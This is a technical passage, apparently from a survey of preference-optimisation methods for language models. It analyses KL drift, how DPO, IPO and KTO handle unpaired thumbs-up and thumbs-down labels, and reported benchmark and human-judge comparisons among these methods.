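Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that offline training can allow unlimited drift from the reference model. In their counterexample, the reference model, which also generates the dataset, can produce two responses but never a third. DPO can learn rewards for the first two that are nearly correct but slightly too low, and the missing probability then goes to the third. Because the reference model gives that response zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite. They prove a similar result for IPO and conjecture that it holds for other offline methods that learn by contrasting responses. They don't analyse KTO.

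A real language model gives every response some probability, so its KL divergence from the reference model can't be infinite. It can still be very large, because the reference model gives most strings of text a probability close to zero.

RLHF avoids the problem if its reward model's scores stay within a fixed range, say from $-R$ to $R$. The optimal policy must do at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference model, which pays no penalty. The extra reward it earns must therefore be at least $\beta$ times its KL divergence. It can't earn more than $2R$ extra, so

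$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\frac{2R}{\beta}.$$

Song and colleagues also tried restoring the missing penalty. Their method, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), uses DPO's loss on the stored pairs and adds a KL penalty computed from fresh samples, which need no labels. They tested it on Reddit summaries using Pythia models, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model size | Method | Win rate (%) | KL from reference (nats) |
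|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4 | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4 | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5 | 49.0 |

The explicit penalty reduced drift by 40% in the smaller model and 29% in the larger one, and the win rates improved. DPO's $\beta$ therefore didn't fully replace a KL penalty, although HyPO has to generate text throughout training to get this benefit. Jiang and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with an additional loss that keeps the stored SFT examples likely under the model. This takes less compute because it needs no new samples, but it doesn't measure what the policy has started to write instead.

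### How drift relates to quality

In 2024 experiments, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of $\beta$ each. They measured KL divergence and used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with those in the dataset. As KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell for all three methods. When $\beta$ allowed the most divergence, the best results came after training on only 25% of the data. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* also describes this rise and fall as common among direct methods.

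The win rates fit a formula from earlier work on reward models. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, and $a$ and $b$ as fitted constants,

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

Quality peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. The formula had about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well, so the results are stronger evidence that quality rises and then falls than that it follows this exact formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) argues that, for learned reward models, the peak must depend on how many comparisons the model was trained on. A limit on drift that suits one dataset may therefore be wrong for another.

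IPO drifted less than DPO at the same $\beta$ and was less prone to this decline. At 6.9 billion parameters, it showed little or no decline. This is better evidence for IPO's finite target than the original bandit simulations, because it comes from language models. However, $\beta$ has a different effect in each loss. In these experiments, IPO's loss was $(\beta\times\text{margin}-1)^2$, which puts the target margin at $1/\beta$, or 10 nats for $\beta=0.1$. DPO's implied probability at that margin is only 0.73, so DPO continues to widen the margin. The experiments didn't include KTO.

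A model trained with DPO can also drift far from the reference model without correcting that model's mistakes. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) checked how often trained models gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Zephyr-7B-DPO did so for 42% of the pairs in one dataset, or 54% after adjusting for length. Without the length adjustment, perfectly optimised DPO would have reached a median of 99% across the values of $\beta$ tested.

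Researchers have found that DPO seldom reverses the reference model's ranking of a pair. Suppose the reference model favours the rejected response by 20 nats. Training must raise the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one by 20 nats just to make the two equally likely. With $\beta=0.1$, the DPO loss has by then dropped from 0.693 to 0.127, leaving little incentive to go further. IPO with $\tau=0.1$ would stop after a relative increase of 5 nats, well short of a reversal. The reference model can therefore strongly influence how the policy ranks responses in the dataset while having little control over what other responses the policy generates.

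### KTO when people mostly agree

With only two possible responses, coverage isn't an issue, which makes it easier to see what KTO's own terms do. Suppose the reference model gives each response a probability of one half. A majority $p$ of people approve of the first response and disapprove of the second, and the others do the reverse. Let $\delta$ be the log-odds of the first response, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ the two probabilities, and $q_i=\sigma(\beta(s_i-z_0))$, where $s_i$ is the log-ratio of response $i$. With both label weights at 1, a calculation from a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues gives

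$$-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}}{\partial\delta}=\beta\,(2p-1)\,\big[\pi_2\,q_1(1-q_1)+\pi_1\,q_2(1-q_2)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the push towards the first response when KTO's baseline, $z_0$, is held fixed during the update. It is positive whenever $p$ exceeds one half, whatever the value of $z_0$. The next table compares this push for KTO, DPO and IPO when 80% of people favour the first response and every coefficient is 1. For KTO, $z_0$ is the exact KL divergence, recalculated for each row. The three losses have different scales, so the signs matter more than the sizes.

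| Probability of first response | DPO push | IPO push | KTO push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (reference) | +0.30 | +0.60 | +0.15 |
| 0.57 | +0.23 | 0 | +0.15 |
| 0.80 | 0 | −2.17 | +0.12 |
| 0.90 | −0.10 | −3.79 | +0.07 |
| 0.99 | −0.19 | −8.59 | +0.008 |

The policy settles at a probability of 0.57 under IPO and 0.80 under DPO. KTO's gradient shrinks but never changes direction, so with enough training the policy approaches certainty. This happens under KTO for any majority, however small, but under DPO only when the records are unanimous.

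KTO's push weakens faster when the coefficient $\beta$ is higher. When the first response reaches 0.90, the push has 99% of its starting strength if $\beta=0.1$, 48% if $\beta=1$ and 4% if $\beta=10$. A higher $\beta$ can therefore keep the policy closer to the reference model in a run of limited length, but it doesn't change the policy that training would eventually reach.

Ethayarajh and colleagues present KTO's pull towards the majority as an advantage. Suppose 60% of people prefer the useful rice reply, the reference model gives it a probability of 0.2, and the vague reply is the only alternative. With $\beta=1$, DPO's optimal policy raises the useful reply's probability only to 0.27, so the minority's choice remains more likely. One would expect this from a KL penalty, because a narrow majority is weak evidence against a strong preference in the reference model. KTO would keep pushing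 the useful reply's probability up, never reaching a balance between the majority's preference and the reference model's. This is good if the reference model is wrong, but bad if the majority is an accident of a small sample.

### Does a rising baseline stop blunt increases?

A baseline that rises with the log-ratios should offset any increase that comes from making many responses more likely at once. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that KTO forces the policy to learn what specifically makes a response desirable.

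The arithmetic partly supports this. With $\beta=0.1$ and a baseline of 0, a desirable response with a log-ratio of 2 has a loss of 0.45. If training adds 10 nats to the log-ratios of this response and of all the mismatched pairs that determine the baseline, the response's log-ratio becomes 12, the baseline becomes 10, and the loss stays at 0.45. But if the mismatched pairs had averaged −10 before the increase, the clamped baseline would be zero both before and after, and the same increase would reduce the loss to 0.23.

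The gradient is a bigger problem for the claim because KTO treats the baseline $z_0$ as a constant in each update, so the gradient leaves out the effect of the baseline's rise. If it included that effect, the benefit of raising every log-ratio equally would cancel exactly. Without it, the gradient from a desirable example pushes up that example's probability whether or not the baseline will rise too.

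A rising baseline can even prolong the push. In the example where both numbers rise by 10, the factor $q(1-q)$ stays at 0.25, but it would have dropped to 0.18 if the baseline had stayed at zero. Training keeps pushing in the same direction even though the loss does not fall.

Undesirable examples limit blunt increases more directly. If good and bad replies share a feature, such as a polite opening, the desirable examples push its probability up and the undesirable ones push it down. These pushes roughly cancel when the labels are balanced and the log-ratios lie at similar distances from the baseline, even if $z_0$ is fixed at zero.

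Ethayarajh and colleagues measured how much the baseline and the reference model contribute to KTO's scores by removing parts of the method. They used the same model and data as in their tests of the curve's shape.

| Training | GSM8K | BBH | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, $z_0=0$ | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO, no reference model | 47.5 | 51.6 | 36.8 | 9.7 |
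| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |

Fixing the baseline at zero lowered KTO's scores by about four points on maths and reasoning but only 0.4 on AlpacaEval 2, the test closest to everyday requests. KTO without the baseline still beat DPO on every test except TydiQA, so the baseline accounts for only part of KTO's lead. The comparison doesn't report KL divergence, so it can't show whether the baseline reduced drift.

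The version without a reference model saves memory by assuming that the reference model gives every response the same probability. The difference $s-z_0$ then equals the response's log-probability plus the policy's entropy. This sum measures how far the response's log-probability is above the policy's average. (The paper prints a minus sign before the entropy, but its definitions give a plus.) Removing the reference model hurt GSM8K and AlpacaEval 2 more than removing the baseline did, though it helped on TydiQA. This version needed $\lambda_D = 1.75$, and changing it to 1.5 or 2 lowered the GSM8K and BBH scores by several points.

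### Early stopping and the learning rate

None of the three losses directly limits how far the model drifts from the reference model, but the length of training and the learning rate partly limit it. In DPO, they determine how far the margin grows on pairs where the recorded choice always goes the same way. IPO's loss stops the margin at its target, but a developer still has to watch for both responses losing probability together. KTO depends on training length and learning rate even when people disagree, because its loss keeps pushing the model towards the majority view.

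A developer can't tell from the training loss when to stop. In their 2024 experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found no strong relationship between a method's loss and its win rate. Among models of the same size, the share of pairs that the implied reward ordered correctly didn't predict win rate any better. A developer therefore has to save intermediate versions of the policy, sample responses from each, and use those samples to measure quality and KL divergence. This brings back some of the text generation that direct methods avoid, but only for evaluation.

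## What can each method do without preference pairs?

DPO and IPO can't learn from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on its own. Both losses depend on the margin between two responses, so a developer who has only single labels must find a second response to each prompt before using either method. KTO can train on the labels directly, but it assumes that each label reflects a comparison between the response and others the model might have given to the same prompt.

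Setting the missing log-ratio to zero would make the DPO and IPO losses computable, but they would be different methods. For a good response with log-ratio $s$, DPO's loss becomes $-\log\sigma(\beta s)$, the cross-entropy that Jung and colleagues start from. IPO's becomes $(s-\frac{1}{2\tau})^2$. With $\tau=0.1$, this loss reaches zero only when the policy makes the good response about 148 times as likely as the reference model does, which is impossible if the reference model already gives that response a probability above 0.7%. Both versions also bring back the partition function $Z(x)$, which cancels only between two responses to the same prompt.

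### Generating a second response

A developer can have a language model write another response to the logged prompt, then ask a person or a judge model to choose between the two. The user's label isn't enough to make that choice. In the Git example, a second reply might be just as bad as the rejected advice to delete the project folder. A new reply might also be better than one that got a thumbs-up. Jung and colleagues mention two published methods that avoid human comparisons. In one, the language model compares its own responses. The other automatically treats the model's responses as rejected, which makes sense only while they are worse than the chosen ones.

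Pairs made with a judge model record the judge's preferences, not the users', and the judge may be unreliable. Girrbach and colleagues took 5,000 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, and had 12 judge models rate each response on its own ten times. The most consistent judges gave their most common rating for a response only 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40–50% of the time. Most ratings were near the top of the scale, so many pairs tied. The table shows how often ratings from two of the judges agreed with GPT-4's preference.

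| Judge | Scale | Agreed (%) | Tied (%) | Disagreed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1 | 42.5 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2 | 27.1 | 11.7 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9 | 69.0 | 14.1 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3 | 33.8 | 31.9 |

Discarding the ties from Llama's five-point ratings leaves 57% of the pairs, and 87% of those agree with GPT-4. A ten-point scale leaves 73% of the pairs, but agreement falls to 84%. InternLM does little better than chance on the pairs it scores differently.

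Showing the judge both responses together can help. It can also help to replace the single rating with an average of all possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. Two replies that would both usually get an 8 might then average 8.3 and 8.1. In Girrbach and colleagues' tests, scores taken from the judge's probabilities improved average accuracy by up to five percentage points.

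IPO's derivation also requires both replies to be sampled independently from the same policy. A logged reply from last month's model and a new reply from today's don't meet that condition. Sampling both replies from today's model would meet it, but would leave the logged reply and its label unused.

### Matching responses to the same prompt

A log may already contain good and bad responses to the same question. If users gave three answers to a question about freezing rice a thumbs-up and two a thumbs-down, a developer can form six pairs without generating any text. $Z(x)$ cancels in each pair because both responses answer the same question.

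But few prompts repeat exactly. After several exchanges, the prompt includes the conversation so far and is almost certainly unique. Matching also discards every prompt whose responses all got the same label, including those on which the model always fails.

The labels in a matched pair usually come from different people, who may have different standards. Suppose one user approves of any reply that helps a little, while another approves only of complete answers. The first might give the vague rice reply a thumbs-up, and the second might give the useful one a thumbs-down because it doesn't explain how to reheat the rice. The resulting pair would teach the model to prefer the vague reply, even though both users might have preferred the useful one if they had compared the two.

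### Pairing responses to different prompts

It is much easier to find a good response to one prompt and a bad response to another. Writing $s_1$ and $s_2$ for their log-ratios under the optimal policy, the difference between their rewards is

$$r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)=\beta(s_1-s_2)+\beta\big(\log Z(x_1)-\log Z(x_2)\big).$$

The second term is zero when both responses answer the same prompt. When the prompts differ, it can have the opposite sign from the first term and be larger in magnitude.

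The two replies to the rice question have rewards of 2 and 1. Suppose the Git question also has only two possible replies, an incomplete one with a reward of −1 and a harmful one with a reward of −3. Users give a thumbs-up when the reward is above zero, so both rice replies get one and neither Git reply does. With $\beta=1$, $\log Z(x)$ is 1.30 for rice and −2.51 for Git.

| Response | Reward | Label | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Log-ratio |
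|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice, useful | 2 | Good | 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.70 |
| Rice, vague | 1 | Good | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| Git, incomplete | −1 | Bad | 0.10 | 0.45 | +1.51 |
| Git, harmful | −3 | Bad | 0.90 | 0.55 | −0.49 |

Suppose a developer pairs the vague rice reply, as chosen, with the incomplete Git reply, as rejected. Their rewards differ by 2, but their log-ratios differ by −1.80. The missing 3.80 is the difference between the two values of $\log Z(x)$. If the developer ignores that term and applies DPO's loss, training will make the vague rice reply more likely and the incomplete Git reply less likely. The optimal policy does the opposite, because the rice question has another reply with a higher reward and the Git question has another reply with a lower one.

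Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Preference Optimization*, use such pairs but give more weight to those whose prompts are similar. Their method, RPO, compares every good response in a batch with every bad one. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, supplies the distance $d_{ij}$ between the prompts of good response $i$ and bad response $j$. The comparison is

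$$c_{ij}=\omega_{ij}\,\beta\,(s_i-s_j),\qquad \omega_{ij}=\frac{e^{-d_{ij}/\kappa}}{\sum_k e^{-d_{ik}/\kappa}},$$

and the loss is the average of $-\log\sigma(c_{ij})$. The constant $\kappa$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. With $\kappa=0.5$ and three bad responses at distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the weights are 0.61, 0.27 and 0.12.

The argument for this weighting is that similar prompts should have similar values of $Z(x)$, and dissimilar prompts get too little weight for differences in $Z(x)$ to matter. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a constant $Z(x)$ and suggest that a neural network could estimate it for each prompt.

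Two prompts can share a topic but differ greatly in difficulty. "State Fermat's last theorem" and "Prove Fermat's last theorem" are close in meaning, yet a model will answer one well and the other badly. RPO's weights for each good response also sum to one, even if no other prompt in the batch resembles its own, so unrelated pairs get as much total weight as close matches would.

In tests on the Anthropic dialogues, GPT-4 compared each model's replies with the dataset's chosen ones. The data for the version without pairs came from splitting every preference pair into two single labels and shuffling them.

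| Method | Llama 2 7B win rate (%) | Llama 2 13B win rate (%) | Mistral 7B win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.7 | 63.3 | 72.3 |
| KTO | 67.8 | 71.5 | 61.1 |
| RPO, split pairs | 61.3 | 70.3 | 75.0 |
| RPO, whole pairs | 68.8 | 72.7 | 78.5 |

Splitting the pairs lowered RPO's win rate on all three models. Without pairs, RPO beat KTO by a wide margin on Mistral but trailed it on both Llama models, so pairing across prompts has no clear advantage over KTO. The weighting seems to matter, since RPO won 68.4% of comparisons on Mistral when every combination had equal weight, fewer than DPO.

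### Why thumbs-up rates don't fit IPO

IPO doesn't strictly need people to compare the two responses directly. Before turning to recorded choices, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues set the target for the difference in log-ratios to the difference between the two responses' average win probabilities, divided by $\tau$. Developers could in principle estimate the two probabilities separately, with different raters. They would still need two responses to the same prompt, because $\log Z(x)$ cancels only when the prompt is the same.

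A thumbs-up rate also scores a single response, but it measures how many people find the response acceptable, so it can rank responses differently than pairwise comparisons would. Suppose everyone finds reply A acceptable, while 60% of people love reply B and 40% dislike it. A's thumbs-up rate is 100% and B's is 60%, but a majority would choose B over A because the 60% who love B prefer it.

If the policy that generated the dataset writes each reply half the time, A's average win probability is 0.45 and B's is 0.55. With $\tau=0.1$, IPO should therefore raise B's log-ratio 1 nat above A's. Using the thumbs-up rates in place of the win probabilities would instead raise A's log-ratio 4 nats above B's.

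### What KTO assumes about a label

An exact baseline for each prompt, $z_0(x)$, would remove $\log Z(x)$ at the RLHF optimum, but KTO uses one estimate, $\hat z_0$, for a whole microbatch. The score is then

$$\beta(s-\hat z_0)=r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\hat z_0,$$

which still contains $\log Z(x)$. Compared with the exact version, every response to a prompt has its score shifted by $\beta(z_0(x)-\hat z_0)$.

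Suppose the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is 15 nats on one prompt, but KTO's microbatch estimate is 5. A response with a log-ratio of 8 is then 7 nats below the average for its prompt but 3 nats above KTO's baseline. The shared baseline therefore favours responses to prompts where training has moved the policy furthest, often because the reference model answered them badly. On prompts the reference model already answered well, the policy may have barely moved, so even a good response can fall below the baseline.

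An exact baseline would correct the scores but not the labels. In the rice and Git example, the vague rice reply has a thumbs-up even though it scores 0.40 below its prompt's exact baseline, and the incomplete Git reply has a thumbs-down even though it scores 1.10 above its baseline. KTO would push both in the wrong direction. The labels would fit the scores only if users judged each reply against what the model usually says to that prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people do this, but a user who sees one reply may judge only whether it helped.

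A related theorem in the KTO paper covers rewards that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. DPO can't tell these rewards apart, but they give different distributions of KTO's values if the reference point stays fixed. Single labels can therefore show whether all the replies to a prompt are good, but the policy can't represent this. If every reply to the rice question gets a thumbs-up, KTO can only raise the probability of the replies in the dataset by lowering that of others that might be equally good.

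### Tests with one response per prompt

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO without pairs by keeping only one response for each prompt, which removed 72% of its training data. They trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations that people wrote and ranked, and GPT-4 compared the model's outputs with the responses that SFT would have used as targets. The win rate fell only from 0.652 to 0.631, which suggests that KTO loses little when the second response is missing. DPO, trained on all the pairs, reached 0.600. The 90% confidence intervals (about ±0.036) overlap, so the experiment doesn't establish that KTO is better than DPO.

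The same team repeated the test on UltraFeedback with the SFT version of Zephyr, where keeping one response per prompt halves the data.

| Training | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | 58.2 | 40.0 | 30.1 | 44.1 |
| KTO, all responses | 58.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 58.0 | 50.0 | 30.7 | 49.9 |

KTO lost about three points on mathematics (GSM8K) and difficult reasoning (BBH), but still scored well above DPO on both. All three models scored similarly on general knowledge (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval).

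In another experiment, the researchers discarded a growing share of the good responses at random before training Llama-7B. After they had removed 90%, about ten bad responses remained for every good one. To compensate, they raised the weight on good responses to 13.33, and KTO still beat DPO trained on the complete pairs.

These tests remove the pairs by training KTO without the other response to the same prompt, but they keep labels that came from the pairs. A response was labelled good because it had been preferred to that other response, so each label was relative to the prompt, as KTO assumes. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this way of turning pairs into labels naive and expect a more careful one to work better.

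The sampling also prevents a prompt's difficulty from affecting its label. If a prompt has one chosen and one rejected response and a program keeps one at random, the example is equally likely to be good or bad, however hard the prompt is. Discarding good responses at random doesn't make any kind of prompt more likely than another to have a bad label. RPO's split pairs have the same property. In a chatbot's log, by contrast, hard prompts would get most of the thumbs-down.

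### When good and bad labels come from different prompts

Jung and colleagues describe a chatbot that writes well but codes badly, so most of its thumbs-up come from writing prompts and most of its thumbs-down from coding prompts. A policy trained on this feedback could reduce its loss by making the logged writing replies more likely and the logged coding replies less likely, without learning what makes a reply good in either field.

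Their method, binary classifier optimisation (BCO), corrects for this by reweighting the bad examples. A small classifier reads only the prompt and estimates the probability $p(\text{good}\mid x)$ that it came from the thumbs-up set. With $r$ as $\beta$ times the log-ratio and $\delta$ as their shift, the loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[\log\sigma(r-\delta)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\left[\frac{p(\text{good}\mid x)}{p(\text{bad}\mid x)}\log\sigma(\delta-r)\right].$$

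If the classifier gives a writing prompt an 80% chance of having a good reply, a bad reply to that prompt gets a weight of 4. For a coding prompt with a 10% chance, the weight is about 0.11. The weighted bad examples then have roughly the same mix of prompts as the good ones, so the type of prompt no longer predicts the label.

BCO's weighting doesn't calculate $Z(x)$ for each prompt, and it can't create missing examples. If no writing reply received a thumbs-down, there are no such examples to give more weight. If only a few did, those few may dominate training. BCO also learns less about coding, because it gives most coding failures little weight.

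A test of this used good responses mainly from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and bad ones mainly from FLAN, a collection of language tasks. The share of prompts with both a good and a bad response varied. When it was 25%, KTO and BCO without reweighting both made StableLM-2-1.6B worse on FLAN prompts than it was after SFT, while BCO with reweighting improved it.

A second test came closer to real feedback. Jung and colleagues used UltraFeedback's helpfulness scores, which rate individual responses from 1 to 5, and treated a 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. These labels don't depend on comparing two responses to the same prompt. The researchers built three datasets, each from one chatbot's responses. KTO failed to improve StableLM on two of them, while BCO improved both StableLM and Mistral-7B on all three. The researchers suggest that KTO may need a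 stronger starting model when the thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses come from different prompts.

The comparison may understate KTO's performance because every method used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. KTO's creators recommend five times that rate for models with about 8 billion parameters, though they advise lower rates for smaller models. The researchers also tested the parts of BCO separately, using StableLM and comparing its replies with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

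| Loss | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.18 |
| With the shift $\delta$ | 13.75 |
| With reweighting | 14.84 |
| With both (BCO) | 16.16 |

Reweighting helped more than the shift, and combining the two worked best. Reweighting the good examples instead gave the best result of any method on one dataset but did worse than no reweighting on another.

### Single labels in a diffusion language model

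*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) applies KTO to diffusion language models, which start with a fully masked response and fill in the tokens over several steps rather than writing from left to right. This makes the exact probability of a complete response impractical to compute, so the paper replaces its logarithm with a lower bound. It estimates the bound by masking the response at random several times and measuring how well the model predicts the missing tokens.

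They also replace KTO's mismatched pairs with a simpler baseline, the average estimated log-ratio of the labelled responses in the batch. Unlike KTO's usual estimate, it can be negative and needs no additional forward pass. All prompts in the batch still share this baseline, so it doesn't remove $\log Z(x)$.

When a batch has equal numbers of good and bad responses, this average equals Jung and colleagues' midpoint. Otherwise, it moves towards the average for the more common label. For example, if nine good responses each have a log-ratio of 4 and one bad response has a log-ratio of −6, the average is 3 and the midpoint is −1.

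The researchers trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct on two datasets and used GPT-4o mini to compare the trained model's replies with the original's. Counting each tie as half a win, the trained model won 65.9% of comparisons on one dataset and 62.3% on the other. With GPT-4.1 mini, a newer judge, the win rates were 63.8% and 62.2%. Although the shared baseline ignores differences between prompts, it raised the win rate by 5.3 to 9.3 points over no baseline across three combinations of $\beta$ and learning rate.

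This study provides less evidence about how KTO compares with DPO. LLaDA-1.5, which others trained with a DPO-style loss, scored 57.2% and 60.3% against the same original model. But its developers used about 350,000 pairs from other sources, while the KTO models were trained on data similar to the test prompts. KTO's single labels again came from preference datasets.

Jindal and colleagues also removed examples of each label in turn and adjusted the weights to compensate. Removing good examples lowered the win rate much more than removing bad ones. This is compatible with the Llama-7B result, which showed that KTO could still beat DPO with 90% of its good examples removed, but didn't show that removing them was harmless.

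### Learning from only good or only bad responses

If a dataset contains only good responses, KTO is close to SFT. Both raise the log-probability of every example, but KTO gives a response less weight as its implicit reward moves away from the baseline, while SFT weights all responses equally. Without bad examples, training also reinforces features that good and bad responses share. If the dataset contains only bad responses, KTO resembles unlikelihood training, with the same decline in weight away from the baseline.

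Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, derive a loss for either case. Their starting point is a policy that imitates the reference model's successful responses:

$$\hat q(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,p(\text{good}\mid x,y)}{P(\text{good}\mid x)}.$$

The denominator is the reference model's success rate on the prompt. With good-or-bad labels, imitating $\hat q$ means training on the good responses and ignoring the rest, which is ordinary SFT on filtered data. To use bad responses, the researchers substitute $1-p(\text{bad}\mid x,y)$ for $p(\text{good}\mid x,y)$. After rescaling and dropping constants, the quantity to maximise becomes

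$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]-\frac{1}{P(\text{bad}\mid x)}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

The first term lowers the probability of bad responses, as unlikelihood training does. The second term comes from the same substitution and keeps the policy from losing the reference model's other responses.

Suppose the reference model gives two good replies probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and a bad one 0.5. The formula gives the KL term a weight of 2. The best policy then gives the bad reply a probability of 0 and the good ones 0.6 and 0.4, in the same ratio as before. With a weight of 3, the bad reply keeps a probability of 0.25. With a weight of 1, the objective has no finite maximum, and training would keep lowering the bad reply's probability forever.

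The combined method, PMPO, uses a coefficient $\alpha$ to balance the two kinds of feedback:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[\log\pi(y\mid x)]-(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[\log\pi(y\mid x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

Abdolmaleki and colleagues report that training only on bad examples requires a KL term, but training only on good ones does not. Their KL divergence runs in the opposite direction from RLHF's, so it averages over responses from the reference model instead of the current policy. Developers can generate those responses once, without labelling them. If the reference model is already in use, they could also take responses from conversations in which users left no feedback.

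PMPO uses a single KL weight, $\beta$, for all prompts, although in its derivation the weight varies by prompt. The derived weight is one over the reference model's failure rate, so it should be 10 on a prompt where one response in ten is bad and 1.25 where eight in ten are. Abdolmaleki and colleagues recommend setting $\beta$ high enough to preserve the good responses.

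## How do the three methods compare in tests of conversation?

DPO, IPO and KTO usually get similar scores in tests of conversation when SFT comes first. When researchers skip SFT, DPO and IPO get much worse and KTO gets only slightly worse. In KTO's strongest result, its creators had people compare each model's replies with those in a dataset, and KTO's replies won more often than DPO's. Later work with more thorough tuning raises doubts about how much of that lead is due to the method. Nearly all of these tests used preference pairs, which the researchers split into single labels for KTO.

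### DPO and KTO with and without SFT

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared DPO and KTO on the Pythia and Llama models they had used to test human-aware losses, with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. The training data combined the Anthropic dialogues, OpenAssistant and SHP, another set of human preferences. Both methods used the same responses, in pairs for DPO and with individual labels for KTO. GPT-4 then compared each model's reply with the one SFT would use as its target, judging helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness.

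After SFT, KTO was competitive with DPO at every model size. Without SFT, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, with statistically significant differences at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The Pythia models showed no significant difference, and the researchers take this as a sign that a model needs a certain capacity before the choice of method matters. A simpler explanation may be that the methods had little room to differ, since preference training added almost nothing to SFT in models of up to 7 billion parameters in the same tests.

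At 13 and 30 billion parameters, KTO without SFT did about as well as KTO after SFT, which was not true of any other method in the paper. Later runs on a newer model, Llama-3 8B, gave a similar result. The model scored 11.3% on AlpacaEval 2 (corrected for length) after KTO alone and 10.6% after SFT and KTO. Those runs used the learning rate recommended for KTO, but they didn't include DPO.

Without SFT, DPO made the models' replies much longer, while KTO left their length about the same. The DPO models rambled and often invented whole conversations, writing the user's messages as well as their own. The judge had instructions to value conciseness, so this problem alone could account for much of the gap in win rates. It is a serious fault in a chatbot, but a developer can mostly avoid it by running SFT first.

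SFT doesn't always stop a DPO-trained model from inventing extra turns of conversation. In one sample from the KTO paper, a user asks for shows similar to *Breaking Bad*. The 30-billion-parameter Llama trained with SFT and KTO names three and stops. The version trained with SFT and DPO gives an answer with asterisks where the titles should be, then makes up a new question from the user, answers it, and continues this way for several more turns. This is a single example chosen by KTO's creators, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

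### People and GPT-4 as judges

The KTO paper also reports a test with human judges. The researchers trained Mistral 7B on OpenAssistant with each method and drew 256 prompts from the dataset's test set. Each prompt was a multi-turn conversation ending with a user message. Workers at an outside annotation service chose between the model's next reply and the one in the dataset. They skipped questions that needed specialist knowledge, such as coding, which left 214 comparisons for each method. The table gives the share of comparisons each model won, with 90% confidence intervals.

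| Judge | DPO win rate (%) | KTO win rate (%) | KTO's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.1 ± 5.7 | 72.9 ± 5.3 | 10.8 |
| GPT-4 | 60.0 ± 3.7 | 65.2 ± 3.6 | 5.2 |

With human judges, KTO won about 156 of its 214 comparisons and DPO about 133. That difference is significant at the 5% level, but the difference with GPT-4 as judge is not. The samples are too small to establish that people notice something in KTO's replies that GPT-4 misses, although Ethayarajh and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why KTO's lead might be larger with human judges. The human and GPT-4 estimates of that lead differ by 5.6 points, with a standard error of about 5.5 if the samples are independent. The human result alone is compatible with a lead of about 2 to 20 points.

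GPT-4's judgements matched individual human judgements 68.7% of the time for KTO and 65.9% for DPO. Given the win rates in the table, chance agreement would be about 57% for KTO and 52% for DPO. GPT-4's judgement of any one conversation is therefore only a rough guide to human opinion. Closer agreement may be unrealistic, since people agreed with each other about as often in the original DPO experiments. Averages over many conversations can still be accurate, provided GPT-4's errors don't favour one method.

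This is the best evidence for KTO in conversation. The prompts have several turns, people wrote and ranked the training data, and the judges were people who didn't work for the researchers. But it covers only one base model and one dataset, and no one compared DPO replies directly with KTO replies. It also leaves out IPO, as do all of the KTO paper's experiments.

### MT-Bench scores for all three methods

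*Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) tested all three methods on MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 conversations, each with a question and a follow-up. The conversations cover writing, roleplay, reasoning, mathematics, coding, extracting information, science and the humanities. GPT-4 scores each answer out of 10.

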